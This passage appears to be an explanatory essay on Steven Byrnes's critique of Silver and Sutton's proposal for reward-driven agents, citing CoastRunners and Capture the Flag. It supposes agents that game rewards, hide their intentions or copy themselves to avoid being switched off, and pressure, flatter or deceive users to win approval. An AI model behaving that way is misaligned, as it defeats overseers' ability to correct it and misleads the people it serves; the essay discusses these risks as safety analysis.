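Designers now deal with such problems by training an agent, watching it, switching it off if it misbehaves, and changing the reward or the environment. For CoastRunners, Byrnes suggests adding waypoints to the reward or deleting the targets. He expects this approach to keep working for some time. But it works only if people can see what is wrong and intervene. An agent that plans well enough in the real world would foresee that intervention would obstruct its goal, and might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

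Byrnes argues that user feedback doesn't remove the difficulty. If every available combination of signals leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, no method of choosing among them can help. Rewarding the user's approval directly could also lead the agent to pressure or manipulate the user into approving. He admits that Silver and Sutton's description is brief and that he may have misread how the two levels fit together.

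He adds that even a correct reward might not be enough, because agents of this type often plan with a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in situations they have never met. He gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because they have learned to judge it as bad, even though taking it would be rewarding. Avoiding it is good for the person, but a designer who predicted their behaviour from the reward would have wrongly expected them to take the drug.

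The evidence from sport supports the first step well. Agents found errors in scores, simulators and hand-written penalties, often ones their designers did not know about. This evidence cannot settle the second step, because a simulated boat has no way to learn that somebody may switch it off, or to prevent it. Byrnes supports his claim that all the proposed rewards would be dangerous by giving examples and challenging readers to write down a safe one. The challenge is reasonable but doesn't prove the claim, and he thinks a solution probably exists.

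The weakest point in Silver and Sutton's proposal is the upper level, which depends on the user's satisfaction. An agent can raise that satisfaction by being helpful, but also by flattering the user or concealing a mistake, and the proposal does not explain how the reward would differ between these cases. The Capture the Flag agents, by contrast, could improve their match results only by playing better, because they could not alter how the game counted captures.

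Byrnes worries less about current language models because he thinks they get most of their behaviour, including a good deal of ordinary decency, from human writing. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to build agents without that influence. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by an investor in the company, says it uses no pre-training and no human data, so what its agents come to want will depend far more on their rewards.
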